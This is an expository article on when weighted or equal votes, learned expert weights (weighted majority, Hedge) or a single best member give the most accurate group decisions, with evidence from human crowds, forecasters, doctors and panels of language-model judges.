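Romaniega Sancho proposes weighting votes by competence, while giving everyone at least one vote and allowing for some error in the weights. He proves that the weighted majority then almost surely approaches certainty of being right, even if most of the population is incompetent. The result requires that some voters are better than chance, that the weights rise steeply enough with competence, and that the errors are small enough compared with the range of weights.

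Suppose 90 per cent of voters have competence 0.4 and 10 per cent have competence 0.8. Under equal votes, a large crowd is almost certainly wrong. If each competent voter has more than three votes, it is almost certainly right. If the group misclassifies 10 per cent of each kind of voter, those it classes as competent need more than 4.3 votes each, and at 20 per cent they need more than 11. At 25 per cent, no number of extra votes is enough, because too many go to the wrong people. This crowd also couldn't find its competent voters by measuring agreement with the majority, since the majority is usually wrong.

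### When equal votes are safer

Equal votes are the safer choice when all members are better than chance, their competences are similar and their records are short. In a group of five, if the weakest member has odds o of being right and nobody's odds exceed o^1.5, simple majority rule is optimal whatever the exact competences are. For example, if the weakest member is right with probability 0.6, the others can have probabilities up to 0.647, and if the weakest has 0.8, the others can have up to 0.889. Testing the members' competence could not improve such a group's decisions, and acting on chance differences in scores could make them worse.

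Outside these ranges, equal votes may still come close to the optimum. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Roy Baharad, Nitzan and Erel Segal-Halevi that this holds for certain distributions of competence between one half and one. How close equal votes come depends on how competence is spread among the voters. In simulations by Abramowitz and colleagues with uniformly distributed competences, five voters with equal votes erred in 10.3 per cent of decisions, compared with 6.4 per cent when a judge set the weights.

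Equal votes are risky when some members may be worse than chance. If two members are each right with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.3, simple majority rule is right with probability 0.571, well below either strong member alone. The group can avoid most of this loss of accuracy without precise weights. If it admits only people who answer at least six of ten test questions correctly, it excludes a member at 0.3 about 95 per cent of the time and a member at 0.9 about once in 600 tests. The group needs a longer record to identify a single outstanding member among colleagues who are all better than chance. Until it has that record, it can give its top scorer extra votes but still let the others overrule that member if they all agree.

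## Learning from experience whom to trust

A group that makes many decisions, and finds out after each one which option was right, can adjust its members' weights as it goes. It then needs no test or prior, and it need not assume that members err independently or that their competence stays the same. However, the guarantee is weaker, because it limits only the group's regret, which is how many more mistakes the group makes than the member who made the fewest. The group can still be wrong every time if all its members are.

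Computer scientists call this problem prediction with expert advice, and call every member an expert, regardless of competence. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, give the example of an investor who predicts each morning whether a share price will rise or fall, after hearing several advisers. The price may move in any way, even in response to the weights the investor gives the advisers, and the advisers may copy one another. Simple majority rule doesn't help here, because most advisers may be wrong every day even if one is always right.

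### The weighted majority algorithm

Suppose one member never errs, but nobody knows which one. The group can follow the majority of its remaining members and expel everyone who makes a mistake. Whenever the group errs, at least half of the remaining members were wrong and are expelled, so a group that starts with N members errs at most log₂ N times, or four times if N is 16. This method fails if nobody is perfect, because the group eventually expels everyone.

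Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, penalize members who err instead of expelling them. Every member starts with a weight of 1, and the group decides by weighted majority. In the main version, whenever the group makes a mistake, it multiplies the weight of each member who erred by a fixed number β between 0 and 1. The paper's bounds on the number of mistakes also hold if the group cuts the weights of erring members after every decision.

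The table follows three members through six decisions, with β = ½ and cuts after every decision.

| Decision | Weights of Anna, Ben and Carla | Members who are right | Weight for the right option | Weight for the wrong option | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Anna | 1 | 2 | Wrong |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | Anna and Ben | 1.5 | 0.5 | Right |
| 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Anna | 1 | 0.75 | Right |
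| 4 | 1, 0.25, 0.125 | Ben and Carla | 0.375 | 1 | Wrong |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Ben and Carla | 0.375 | 0.5 | Wrong |
| 6 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 | Ben and Carla | 0.375 | 0.25 | Right |

By the third decision, Anna outweighs both her colleagues together. She loses that power after two mistakes in a row. The group errs three times, once more than Ben, who has the best record. It would have erred only twice under simple majority rule, so the algorithm does not always improve on simple majority rule in a short run.

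### The mistake bound

In *Learning from Experts*, Charikar (2013) proves an upper bound on the group's mistakes when β = ½. Let M be the number of mistakes the group makes and m the number its best member makes. The proof compares an upper and a lower bound on the members' total weight, which starts at N.

When the group errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, the total weight is therefore at most N × (¾)^M. The best member alone still has a weight of (½)^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that. So

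(½)^m ≤ N × (¾)^M,

and taking logarithms to base 2 and dividing by log₂(4/3) = 0.415 gives

M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ N).

If there are 16 members and the best of them errs 10 times, the limit is 2.41 × (10 + 4) = 33.7, so the group errs at most 33 times, however many decisions it makes. Doubling the number of members adds only 2.41 to the limit, so the group can consult many people of unknown skill without raising the limit much. The limit is lower when several members are good. Littlestone and Warmuth prove that if k members each err at most m times, N/k can replace N in the formula. If four of the 16 members each err at most 10 times, the group errs at most 28 times.

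The bound is of little use when even the best member errs often. If that member is wrong in 300 of 1,000 decisions, the limit is 732 mistakes, although tossing a coin would produce only about 500. A milder cut of β = 0.9 lowers the limit to 670, since Littlestone and Warmuth's general formula then gives about 2.05m + 13.5 log₂ N, but no value of β brings the multiple of m down to 2. When the best member errs only 10 times, this milder cut raises the limit from 33 to 74, because the group takes longer to stop listening to bad members.

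### Why choosing at random helps

The factor of two comes from the group's predictability. Suppose one member always votes for option A, another always votes for B, and the right option is always the one the group is about to reject. The group is wrong every time, but one of the two members is wrong at most half the time. So no predictable rule can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best member makes.

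The group can avoid this by choosing each option with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, which is the same as following one member drawn at random with probability proportional to weight. If 51 per cent of the weight is on the wrong side, a weighted vote is certain to err, while the random choice errs with probability 0.51. This assumes that which option is correct does not depend on the draw, though it may depend on the weights.

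With β = ½, Charikar's limit on the expected number of mistakes becomes 1.39m + 2 ln N. For 16 members, the best of whom errs 10 times, the limit is 19.4 instead of 33. Smaller cuts to the weights of members who err bring the multiple of m as close to 1 as the group likes. With β = ¾, the limit is 1.15m + 4 ln N, or 356 when the best of the 16 members errs 300 times.

When competences are known and errors are independent, randomising can only reduce accuracy, because it sometimes picks the less probable option. Here it protects the group against the worst possible sequence of outcomes. If outcomes do not depend on the group's choices, a weighted vote may well do better than the random choice.

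### Hedge and multiplicative weights

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extend the method from right and wrong answers to losses of any size between 0 and 1. In their example, a gambler who keeps losing at the races lets his friends bet for him. Before each race he divides a fixed sum among them in proportion to their weights, and afterwards he multiplies each friend's weight by β raised to the power of that friend's loss. Freund and Schapire call this algorithm Hedge. Arora and colleagues describe a similar algorithm, multiplicative weights, which multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss for a small number η. They report that researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory discovered the idea repeatedly, and that similar methods appeared in game theory as early as the 1950s.

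In Hedge, β can be written as e^(−η), where η is the learning rate, which sets how sharply the group reacts to a loss. Over T decisions, the expected regret is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The proof again uses the total weight. The best member's final weight is e^(−ηm), where m is now that member's total loss. If F is the group's expected loss on one decision, that decision multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηF + η²/8), according to a standard inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma. If L is the group's expected loss over all T decisions, it follows that

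e^(−ηm) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8),

and taking logarithms gives the limit on L − m. Its first term is the cost of finding out who is good, which is lower if the group reacts sharply. The second is the cost of reacting to chance, which is lower if the group reacts mildly. The two costs balance when η = √(8 ln N/T), and the regret is then at most

√((T/2) ln N).

With 100 members and 10,000 decisions, this limit is √(5,000 × 4.605), or about 152 more mistakes than the best member makes. The learning rate is about 0.061, so each mistake reduces a member's weight by about 6 per cent. (Freund and Schapire's own, looser bound gives 308 extra mistakes.) Four times as many decisions double the limit to 303 but halve the extra mistakes per hundred decisions, from 1.5 to 0.8. The group's error rate therefore approaches the best member's or falls below it, whatever produces the outcomes.

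*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) shows that no method can guarantee a regret appreciably below this limit when both the number of members and the number of decisions are large. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) proves that, for multiplicative weights, the limit cannot be lowered even with two members, if there are enough decisions. In its worst sequence for 10,000 decisions, the two members take turns being right for the first 9,000. The learner keeps giving slightly more weight to whoever was right last, who will be wrong next. One member is then right in all of the last 1,000 decisions, but the learner takes time to shift its weight to that member. With the best learning rate, the regret on this sequence is about 56, compared with the limit of 59.

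Few real sequences are as difficult as the worst case. Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy (2020) find that Hedge achieves the best possible rate both in the worst case and when the data are independent draws from one distribution. In some intermediate cases, however, it does not achieve the best possible rate if the group fixes the schedule of learning rates in advance.

### Comparison with log-odds weights

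Log-odds weights approach fixed values as evidence accumulates, but learned weights keep moving apart. After a hundred decisions, a member with competence 0.9 has made about 10 mistakes and a member with competence 0.6 about 40. If each mistake halves a member's weight, the first member's weight is then about a billion (2³⁰) times the second's. Six members at 0.6 who agree can always overrule the stronger member under log-odds weights, but under the learned weights they lose that power after about nine decisions on average.

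Log-odds weights measure the strength of a vote as evidence, whereas the learned weight is closer to the probability that the member is the one to follow. Suppose that exactly one member has useful judgement and errs independently with probability ε, while everyone else's vote is uninformative. If each member is equally likely at first to be that person, the probability that it is a particular member, after that member has made m mistakes, is proportional to (ε/(1 − ε))^m. This is the learned weight β^m with β = ε/(1 − ε), so halving a member's weight after each mistake is right if the useful member errs a third of the time.

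A learning group therefore gradually moves towards the expert rule, even when a vote would be more accurate. On the panel with two members at 0.9 and three at 0.6, one of the two strongest members soon has a slightly better record than the other and decides nearly every case. The group's accuracy approaches 0.900, while log-odds weights would give 0.927 if errors are independent. The regret bound allows this because it only limits how much worse the group does than its best single member.

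One remedy is to add whole voting rules to the pool, since Littlestone and Warmuth allow any method of prediction to serve as a member. Seven rules can be optimal for five members whose ranking is known, and 81 if the ranking is unknown. If the group uses Hedge on these 81 rules for 10,000 decisions, its regret relative to the best of them is at most 148. The best weighted vote on this panel errs about 734 times, so the group should expect at most 882 mistakes, compared with about 1,000 for either of the strongest members. The guarantee beats the expert rule after about 3,100 decisions. The approach soon becomes impractical as groups grow, since nine members would require tens of billions of rules.

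### Learning the best committee

Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, look for a more efficient way to learn the best vote. They measure how far the group falls short of the best committee or the best weighted vote, rather than the best single member. They assume that the questions are independent draws from one distribution, that each member's competence is stable and differs from everyone else's, and that members err independently. The group collects every member's answer to each question and then learns which answers were right.

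In their first method, successive expert elimination, the group starts with all members and takes a simple majority vote. It estimates each member's competence with a margin of error that shrinks as it gains experience. Once some members are clearly weaker than others, even allowing for the margins of error, the group calculates whether the weaker ones still improve the majority's accuracy, and drops them if they do not. The group does not have to compare every possible committee, because the best committee with equal votes always consists of the most competent members, down to some cut-off.

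The second method keeps every member and learns how much weight to give each vote. Before each vote, the group raises its estimate of each member's competence to the top of the margin of error, then uses the weights that would be best if these optimistic estimates were true. Calculating the weights covers every combination of right and wrong members, so it becomes slow for large groups.

Liu and Etesami tested both methods on simulated members and on panels of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, over at most 10,000 questions. The LLMs answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ). The last column shows the accuracy of a general-purpose learning algorithm they used for comparison.

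| Members and task | Method | Best possible vote | Accuracy reached | Comparison algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 simulated members | Elimination | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.370 |
| 9 LLMs, GSM8K | Learned weights | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.604 |
| 5 LLMs, CommonsenseQA | Elimination | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.664 |
| 5 LLMs, BoolQ | Learned weights | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.694 |

The methods reached or nearly reached the best vote in all four cases. On the mathematics problems, one algorithm lost the equivalent of 587 correct answers while learning the weights, compared with 3,443 for the other. But the table doesn't include the accuracy of the best single LLM, so we can't tell from it how much the vote gained over following that model.

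The theory is also less reassuring than the experiments. For elimination, the shortfall is at most of order N log T/ε², where ε is the smallest difference between two members' competences. In the simulation ε was 0.01, so this expression exceeds a million for a run of only 10,000 questions, which makes the guarantee uninformative. Learned weights have a more useful bound, of order √(NT log T).

Liu and Etesami also state that their guarantees hold when errors are correlated, because the methods use only each member's own competence. This is doubtful if the aim is to find the most accurate vote, because a method that treats errors as independent may settle on the wrong committee. Running Hedge on a pool of voting rules avoids this problem, since it scores each rule by its own record.

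### When the best member changes

A member who is good at first may fall behind when conditions change, and ordinary learned weights are slow to respond. If each mistake halves a member's weight, a member who has made 50 more mistakes than the leader has 2⁻⁵⁰ of the leader's weight. Even if that member never errs again, the leader must make another 50 mistakes before their weights are equal.

Littlestone and Warmuth's solution is to stop cutting a member's weight once it falls below a small fraction of the total. If that fraction is a thousandth, a newly excellent member catches up after the leader has made about ten mistakes. The group's total number of mistakes is then at most a constant times a sum that includes, for each period, log N plus the number of mistakes made by that period's best member. The group does not need to know when the periods begin or how many there are.

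*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) compares the group with the best schedule of members, where a schedule can switch from one member to another over time. For losses where learning which of N members is best adds an extra loss proportional to log N, the group's extra loss relative to a schedule with k switches in T decisions is at most of order k log N + k log(T/k). The first term comes from choosing a new member at each switch, and the second from choosing when to switch. The algorithms still need only one weight per member.

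Allowing for switches raises the bound on a group's regret, because there are far more schedules than members. With 100 members, 10,000 decisions that are each either right or wrong, and four switches, there are about e^56.7 schedules. If a group could run Hedge with every schedule as a member of the pool, its regret relative to the best schedule would be at most 532, instead of 152 relative to the best single member. Allowing for switches is worthwhile if the best schedule makes at least 380 fewer mistakes than the best single member, and a smaller difference may be enough, since both regret figures are worst cases.

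A group might instead discount old mistakes. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if it discounts them too quickly, its average discounted regret may not approach zero, however long it continues. For example, if each decision counts 10 per cent less with every new one, the latest decision always accounts for at least a tenth of the total weight, and no method can guarantee against an error on it. The average can approach zero if the weights shrink slowly enough for their sum to grow without limit, as when a mistake made t decisions ago counts 1/√(t + 1) as much as a new one.

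### Late, rare or missing outcomes

All these guarantees assume that the group learns the outcome of each decision before making the next. If each outcome arrives nine decisions late, the group can run ten copies of Hedge in rotation, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last decision before its next turn. This raises the limit on total regret by a factor of √10, from 152 to 480 for 100 members and 10,000 decisions. When results take decades to appear, the group may never collect enough outcomes to learn anything useful.

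Rare feedback does similar harm. If the group checks a random tenth of its decisions and updates the weights only after those, the limit is again 480. The checks must be random. A hospital that investigates only cases where a patient complained learns who does well on those cases, and members who know which decisions will be checked can take care over those alone.

Sometimes a group's choice determines what it finds out. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid it. Learning methods for such cases must sometimes take the less favoured option to learn its outcome, which may be too costly or dangerous. Liu and Etesami point out that EXP4, a standard method of this kind, is also guaranteed only to match the best single member.

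If a group never learns which of its decisions were right, no rule can guarantee that its regret will be a small share of the decisions. Suppose two members always disagree and one of them is always right. Any rule for choosing between them will, on average, err at least half the time either when the first member is the right one or when the second is, while the right member never errs. Such a group has to rely on what it already believes about its members, or on agreement among a larger number of them, which is misleading when they share errors.

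## Evidence on human crowds and their best members

A group that wants to follow its best member has to identify that person before the decision. Many studies instead compare a crowd with whoever turned out to be most accurate, which makes the expert rule look more accurate than it would be in practice. If thirty students who each have competence 0.62 take a fifty-question test, the top score averages about 0.76 through luck alone. In a fair comparison, researchers pick one person based on earlier results and score that person on later questions.

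### Votes in classrooms and surveys

Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, tested Condorcet's theorem on 127 multiple-choice tests that he had given his undergraduate classes. For each test he added an imaginary student who always chose the most popular answer in the class. The real students answered 61.7 per cent of questions correctly on average, and the imaginary student 86.6 per cent. The imaginary student beat the class average in every test. The top student in each class averaged 92.1 per cent, but Miller could identify that student only from the results. The imaginary student matched or beat the top student in 28 per cent of the tests and typically came third. Miller did not check whether the best student on one test also did well on the next, so we cannot tell from his data whether the imaginary student would have beaten a real student picked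 beforehand.

Students' errors in these classes were not independent. Some questions had an attractive wrong answer that many students chose, and when Miller reused such a question in a later year, many students again chose the same wrong answer.

Miller also used American election surveys from 1984 and 1988, with 1,989 and 1,775 respondents. He checked whether they knew, for example, which presidential candidate was more liberal or favoured higher defence spending. Across sixteen such questions, an average of 51 per cent answered correctly, 10 per cent answered incorrectly and 39 per cent saw no difference or had no view. The majority of those who gave a definite answer was right on all sixteen questions. Only 15.5 per cent of respondents in 1984 and 11.5 per cent in 1988 answered all eight of their year's questions correctly.

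Crowds owe much of their success to consistency. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* covers 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas. On a single question, the crowd's answer beat only about 65 per cent of its members' answers. But different people beat the crowd on different questions, so only a few beat it over a whole set. Someone choosing one adviser for many decisions therefore needs a person who is reliably good, and one impressive answer is weak evidence of that.

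In *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, Hastie and Kameda (2005) compared nine group decision rules, first in a simulation and then in an experiment with people. Majority and plurality rules did about as well as much more laborious ones, such as averaging every member's rating of every option. Cognition and Culture's *Long live the majority* (2006) objects that the simulated members were equally expert, which disadvantages the rule of following the best member. The objection is fair because, as with Condorcet's theorem, a comparison among equals cannot show that a majority outperforms a real expert.

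### Why averages of estimates do well

Much of the research is about estimating numbers, such as a weight or next year's inflation rate, and groups usually average their members' estimates. The best-known example is Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) reports that the average of about 800 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

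Averaging reduces error when some people guess too high and others too low. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 90 and 115. Their errors are 10 and 15, but the average of their guesses, 102.5, is wrong by only 2.5. Psychologists say that such guesses "bracket" the truth. If the two people guess 110 and 115 instead, the average is wrong by 12.5, which is the same as their average error. The error of the average is never larger than the average error of the individual estimates, and it is smaller whenever the estimates bracket the truth.

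Averaging two people's estimates beats the better estimate only when the two fall on opposite sides of the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If both err on the same side, the average is never closer than the better estimate. If they err on opposite sides by e and f, with e the smaller error, the average is off by (f − e)/2, which is less than e only when f is less than 3e.

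Numerical estimates can offset each other's errors when some are too high and others too low (bracketing), but votes between two options cannot, because every wrong vote goes to the same option. The majority is right only if right votes outnumber wrong ones. When most members are wrong, the majority does worse than the group's average member, because some members are right. Evidence that averages beat experts at estimating numbers is therefore only indirect evidence about majority rule.

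### Picking the best forecaster in advance

In early 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of roughly fifty economists over the previous six months. His forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) use his case in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* to introduce a systematic test, which covered 31,700 estimates by nearly 1,400 people in 40 sets of laboratory data and about 28,000 professional forecasts of six American economic indicators from 1969 to 2009. In each case they chose the best member using only earlier results.

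The table gives each method's error as a share of the average member's error, so lower is better. The small crowds are averages of the top two to ten members, and the figures are means over those nine sizes.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best member in the latest round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best member over the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
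| Small crowd, chosen on the latest round | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small crowd, chosen on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Averaging everyone beat the member with the best overall record in 27 of the 40 laboratory data sets and for all six economic indicators. Averaging a small crowd of top-ranked members did about as well as averaging everyone, or better. Choosing such a crowd takes only a rough ranking, because a group that cannot tell its best member from its third best can still include both. When Mannes and colleagues ranked economists on the latest round alone, averaging the top three was enough to beat the average of the whole panel. The published version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), extends the analysis to 90 data sets and recommends averaging about five judges.

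People seldom choose this way unprompted. Mannes and colleagues asked 80 students to make 24 forecasts of an interest rate using a panel of eleven economists, whose past errors they could see. Students who could follow either one economist or the average of all eleven followed one economist 80 per cent of the time. The average had an error of 0.48 percentage points over the whole period, smaller than the errors of eight of the eleven economists, and only 16 of the 80 students did better. When students could also average any subset, they mostly did so, but most often they chose only two economists. Always averaging the previous round's top two would have given an error of 0.51 points, compared with 0.47 for the top three and 0.46 for the top six.

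One reason for this reluctance is a mistaken belief about averages. In another survey by Mannes and colleagues, 96 adults read about five forecasters whose errors averaged 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. When asked how large the error would be if someone averaged all five forecasts, 67 answered 30. The error would be that large only if all five forecasts always fell on the same side of the truth.

### The forecast combination puzzle

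In economic forecasting, averages that weight all forecasts equally often do better than averages with weights calculated from past errors. This is surprising because, if some forecasters are better than others, giving the better ones more weight should improve the average. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after comparing forecasts of economic growth in seven countries.

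Equal weights can match or beat estimated ones largely because the gain from the right weights is often small, while the errors in estimating them are large. Suppose two forecasters make unbiased, independent and normally distributed errors, with variances of 1 and 1.44. The best weights are inversely proportional to these variances, or 0.59 and 0.41, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.590. Equal weights give 0.610. A group that estimates the variances from ten past forecasts will often get the weights badly wrong, and its average error variance is about 0.643. It needs about 28 past forecasts before estimated weights do as well as equal ones. For quarterly forecasts that means seven years, during which either forecaster may have improved or declined. All three combinations still beat the better forecaster alone, whose error variance is 1.

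This problem with numerical judgments is similar to the one that short records cause for log-odds weights. *A hypothesis test algorithm for determining when weighting individual judgments reliably improves collective accuracy* (2024) treats the issue as a statistical test, under which a group should weight its members unequally only if it can estimate their abilities precisely enough.

In a 2013 paper, Genre, Kenny, Meyler and Timmermann tested many methods of weighting the forecasts in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They found that few beat the simple average for economic growth or unemployment, although the evidence for weighting was stronger for inflation.

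### Weighting people by what they add

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a weighting that did beat the simple average. They measured each member's contribution by comparing the crowd's past scores with and without that member. Suppose three people put the probability of an event at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and the event happens. On a scale from 0 to 100, where a forecast of 0.5 earns 75, the crowd's average of 0.5 scores 75. Without the first person it would have scored 51, so that person contributed 24 points. Without the third it would have scored 87.75, so that person's contribution was −12.75 points. Budescu and Chen dropped everyone whose average contribution was negative and weighted the rest in proportion to their contributions.

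Budescu and Chen tried this on forecasts of 104 current events by 420 volunteers, each of whom had forecast at least ten.

| How they combined the forecasts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weighted by contribution, positive contributors only | 88.3 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 86.5 |
| Equal weights, everyone | 83.7 |
| Weighted by past score, top 220 only | 80.1 |
| Weighted by past score, everyone | 77.4 |

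Weights based on members' own past scores did worse than no weights, another case of the combination puzzle. Budescu and Chen explain that nearly everyone scores well on some events and badly on others, so past scores are a poor guide to who knows more. Contribution scores are higher for people who are right when the crowd is wrong, and these people are more useful to the crowd.

The weights for each event came from all the other events, including later ones. A stricter test took 90 new events in order and based the weights only on events already settled. Contribution weights gave an average score of 87.9, against 83.6 for equal weights, and did better on 71 of the 90 events. Budescu and Chen call this a 39 per cent improvement, but applying their formula to the two averages gives 26 per cent. On the sixteen economic events, contribution weights lowered the average score from 83.7 to 78.6.

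Budescu and Chen then applied the method to the European Central Bank's survey from 1999 to 2011, again using only earlier years to set the weights. For inflation, contribution weights scored 61.0 and equal weights 57.9. For economic growth, neither reached 57.2, the score for treating all seven possible ranges as equally likely, so there was apparently little expertise for any weighting to find. The best inflation forecasts came from a plain average of the top six contributors, which scored 62.6. Budescu and Chen chose six after trying every group size on the same twelve years, so a group that chooses the number in advance should expect a somewhat lower score. Forecasts from only the top one or two contributors were less accurate than the average of the whole panel.

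### Large contests with long records

Goldstein and colleagues studied a contest that is more favourable to individuals. In fantasy football, contestants pick real footballers for an imaginary team and earn points when those players do well. Each week they also name a captain, whose points count double. The researchers ranked 61,635 contestants on their results in earlier seasons, then compared their choices of captain over the 38 weeks of the 2012/13 season.

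A contestant picked at random earned an average of 212 points from their choices of captain. The most popular captain among all 61,635 contestants earned about 280 over the season. Contestants ranked in the top ten beforehand averaged about 302, so individuals chosen in advance beat the whole crowd on average. The favourite captain of the top-ranked contestants also earned more than 300 points for every crowd size up to 10,000, although 93 per cent of the top 10,000 contestants earned no more than 300 themselves. The advantage of the top ten is less certain than these averages suggest because it rests on a few people in a single season.

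A model in the same paper shows how a vote can include too many members. The member ranked m is right with probability ½ + 0.3 × 0.98^(m − 1), so the best member is right with probability 0.8 and each further member is slightly closer to a coin-tosser. Simple majority rule is most accurate with the top 61 members, who reach the right decision with probability about 0.998. With 10,000 members, the probability falls to about 0.62 because the votes of near coin-tossers outweigh the informed ones.

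The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, also selected people on their records. Its thousands of volunteers forecast world events in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. After each year, the project moved roughly the top 2 per cent into teams of "superforecasters". Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 30 per cent of them dropped out of the top 2 per cent the following year. If the rankings had been pure luck, about 98 per cent would have dropped out. A long run of scored forecasts can therefore identify a good group fairly reliably, though any one member may do less well later.

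The project gave more weight to forecasters with better records and to recent forecasts, then moved the weighted average closer to 0 or 1. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters hold different evidence. If three calibrated forecasters start from even odds and independent evidence leads each to 0.7, their combined evidence supports a probability of 0.93, but their average is still 0.7. If all three based their forecasts on the same report, 0.7 is already right, and the adjustment would make the forecast overconfident.

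Tetlock and Gardner say that the project beat the tournament's control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. The project also trained its forecasters and let many of them work in teams, so these margins do not measure the value of selection or weighting alone.

### When pooled diagnoses beat the best doctor

Medical diagnosis is closer to the dichotomous choice model, because a doctor often has to decide whether a patient has a disease. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. The doctors had worked alone, and their answers were combined into simulated groups. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, the researchers tried majority rule and a rule that follows the most confident doctor.

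Under both rules, groups outperformed their best doctor when the members were about equally accurate, but did worse than that doctor when accuracy varied widely. Theory predicts the same pattern for panels of three independent members. If the best doctor is right with probability 0.85, a majority vote is right with probability 0.912 when the other two are each right with probability 0.80, but only 0.809 when they are each right with probability 0.65.

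*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine. In both studies, the best doctor is the one who turned out to be the most accurate. A hospital that had to guess who that was would sometimes guess wrong, so pooling should be the better choice over a wider range of differences in accuracy than the comparison suggests. The spine study recommends pooling when nothing is known about individual accuracy, since groups reliably beat the average reader.

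A hospital can also select people by their qualifications, which it knows beforehand. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined independent diagnoses of online cases into a ranked list. Groups of non-specialist doctors outperformed individual specialists, even on cases from the specialists' own fields. The comparison was with typical specialists, so an outstanding one might still have beaten the groups.

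The gains can be larger when doctors can name any condition than when they choose between two options. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* covers 1,333 cases of this open-ended kind. Each doctor's first choice earned one point, the second half a point and so on, and the group chose the condition with the most points. Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses* reports that accuracy was 46 per cent for one diagnostician and 76 per cent for ten. If there were only two options and each person was independently right 46 per cent of the time, a majority would be right even less often than one person. With many possible answers, wrong diagnoses can be spread across different conditions, so the right one can come first without majority support.

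Pooling decisions also makes the result depend less on which doctor a patient sees. In *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021) found that pooling reduced differences in accuracy and in the tendency to favour one answer over the other. They found this in cancer diagnosis, fingerprint analysis and forecasting. A patient may value this consistency even where one exceptional doctor would be slightly more accurate.

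### Conditions that favour the crowd, a few members or one person

The whole crowd is the best choice when members are similarly skilled or their records are too short to rank them, provided that most members have some relevant knowledge and they do not all make the same mistakes. When members give numerical estimates, the error of the averaged estimate is never larger than the members' average error. A majority vote, however, can do worse than a randomly picked member on questions that mislead most people.

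A selected few do better when records give a rough but genuine ranking. Most of the evidence concerns numerical forecasts, for which three to six people are usually enough. The best number for votes varies more and depends partly on the mix of easy and hard questions. The Santa Fe Institute describes a model in which moderately sized groups beat larger ones because most questions are easy and a few are hard. For example, suppose members are right with probability 0.9 on four-fifths of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. One person is then right 80 per cent of the time, and a majority of five is right 85.7 per cent of the time. A very large crowd is right only 80 per cent of the time, because it gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong.

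One person should decide when that person is far better than the others and the group can establish this beforehand. Mannes and colleagues give the example of a cardiac arrest in a restaurant, where it makes sense to call for a doctor rather than poll the diners. A qualification is good evidence there because the gap in knowledge is so large. Among professionals in the same field the gap is usually much smaller, and a group needs a long record on similar questions to tell greater skill from luck. Even then, following one person gives up the independent evidence of the next best members, so the best member's advantage must be large enough to outweigh that loss.

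## Panels of AI models against the best single model

Researchers can test every language model on the same thousands of questions, so they can rank the members of an AI panel more precisely than most committees can rank their own members. They can also run one model many times. A group that consults AI can therefore follow the best model, poll several models, or poll the best one repeatedly.

### Judges of nearly equal accuracy

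*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested sixteen small language models as judges of other models' work. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts. For each verdict, it saw a question, a reference answer and a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. The questions covered mathematics, science and general reasoning.

The best judge, Phi-4, was right in 89.55 per cent of cases. Laddha and colleagues then formed all ten juries of three from the five best judges and took a majority vote in each. The best jury scored 89.61 per cent, about 39 more correct verdicts than Phi-4 out of 64,824, and the worst scored 88.82 per cent. The best jury's lead of 0.06 points is half the paper's standard error for a single accuracy figure, and that jury was the best of ten. The experiment provides no real evidence that voting helped. A jury of three also needs three times as many model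 runs as a single judge.

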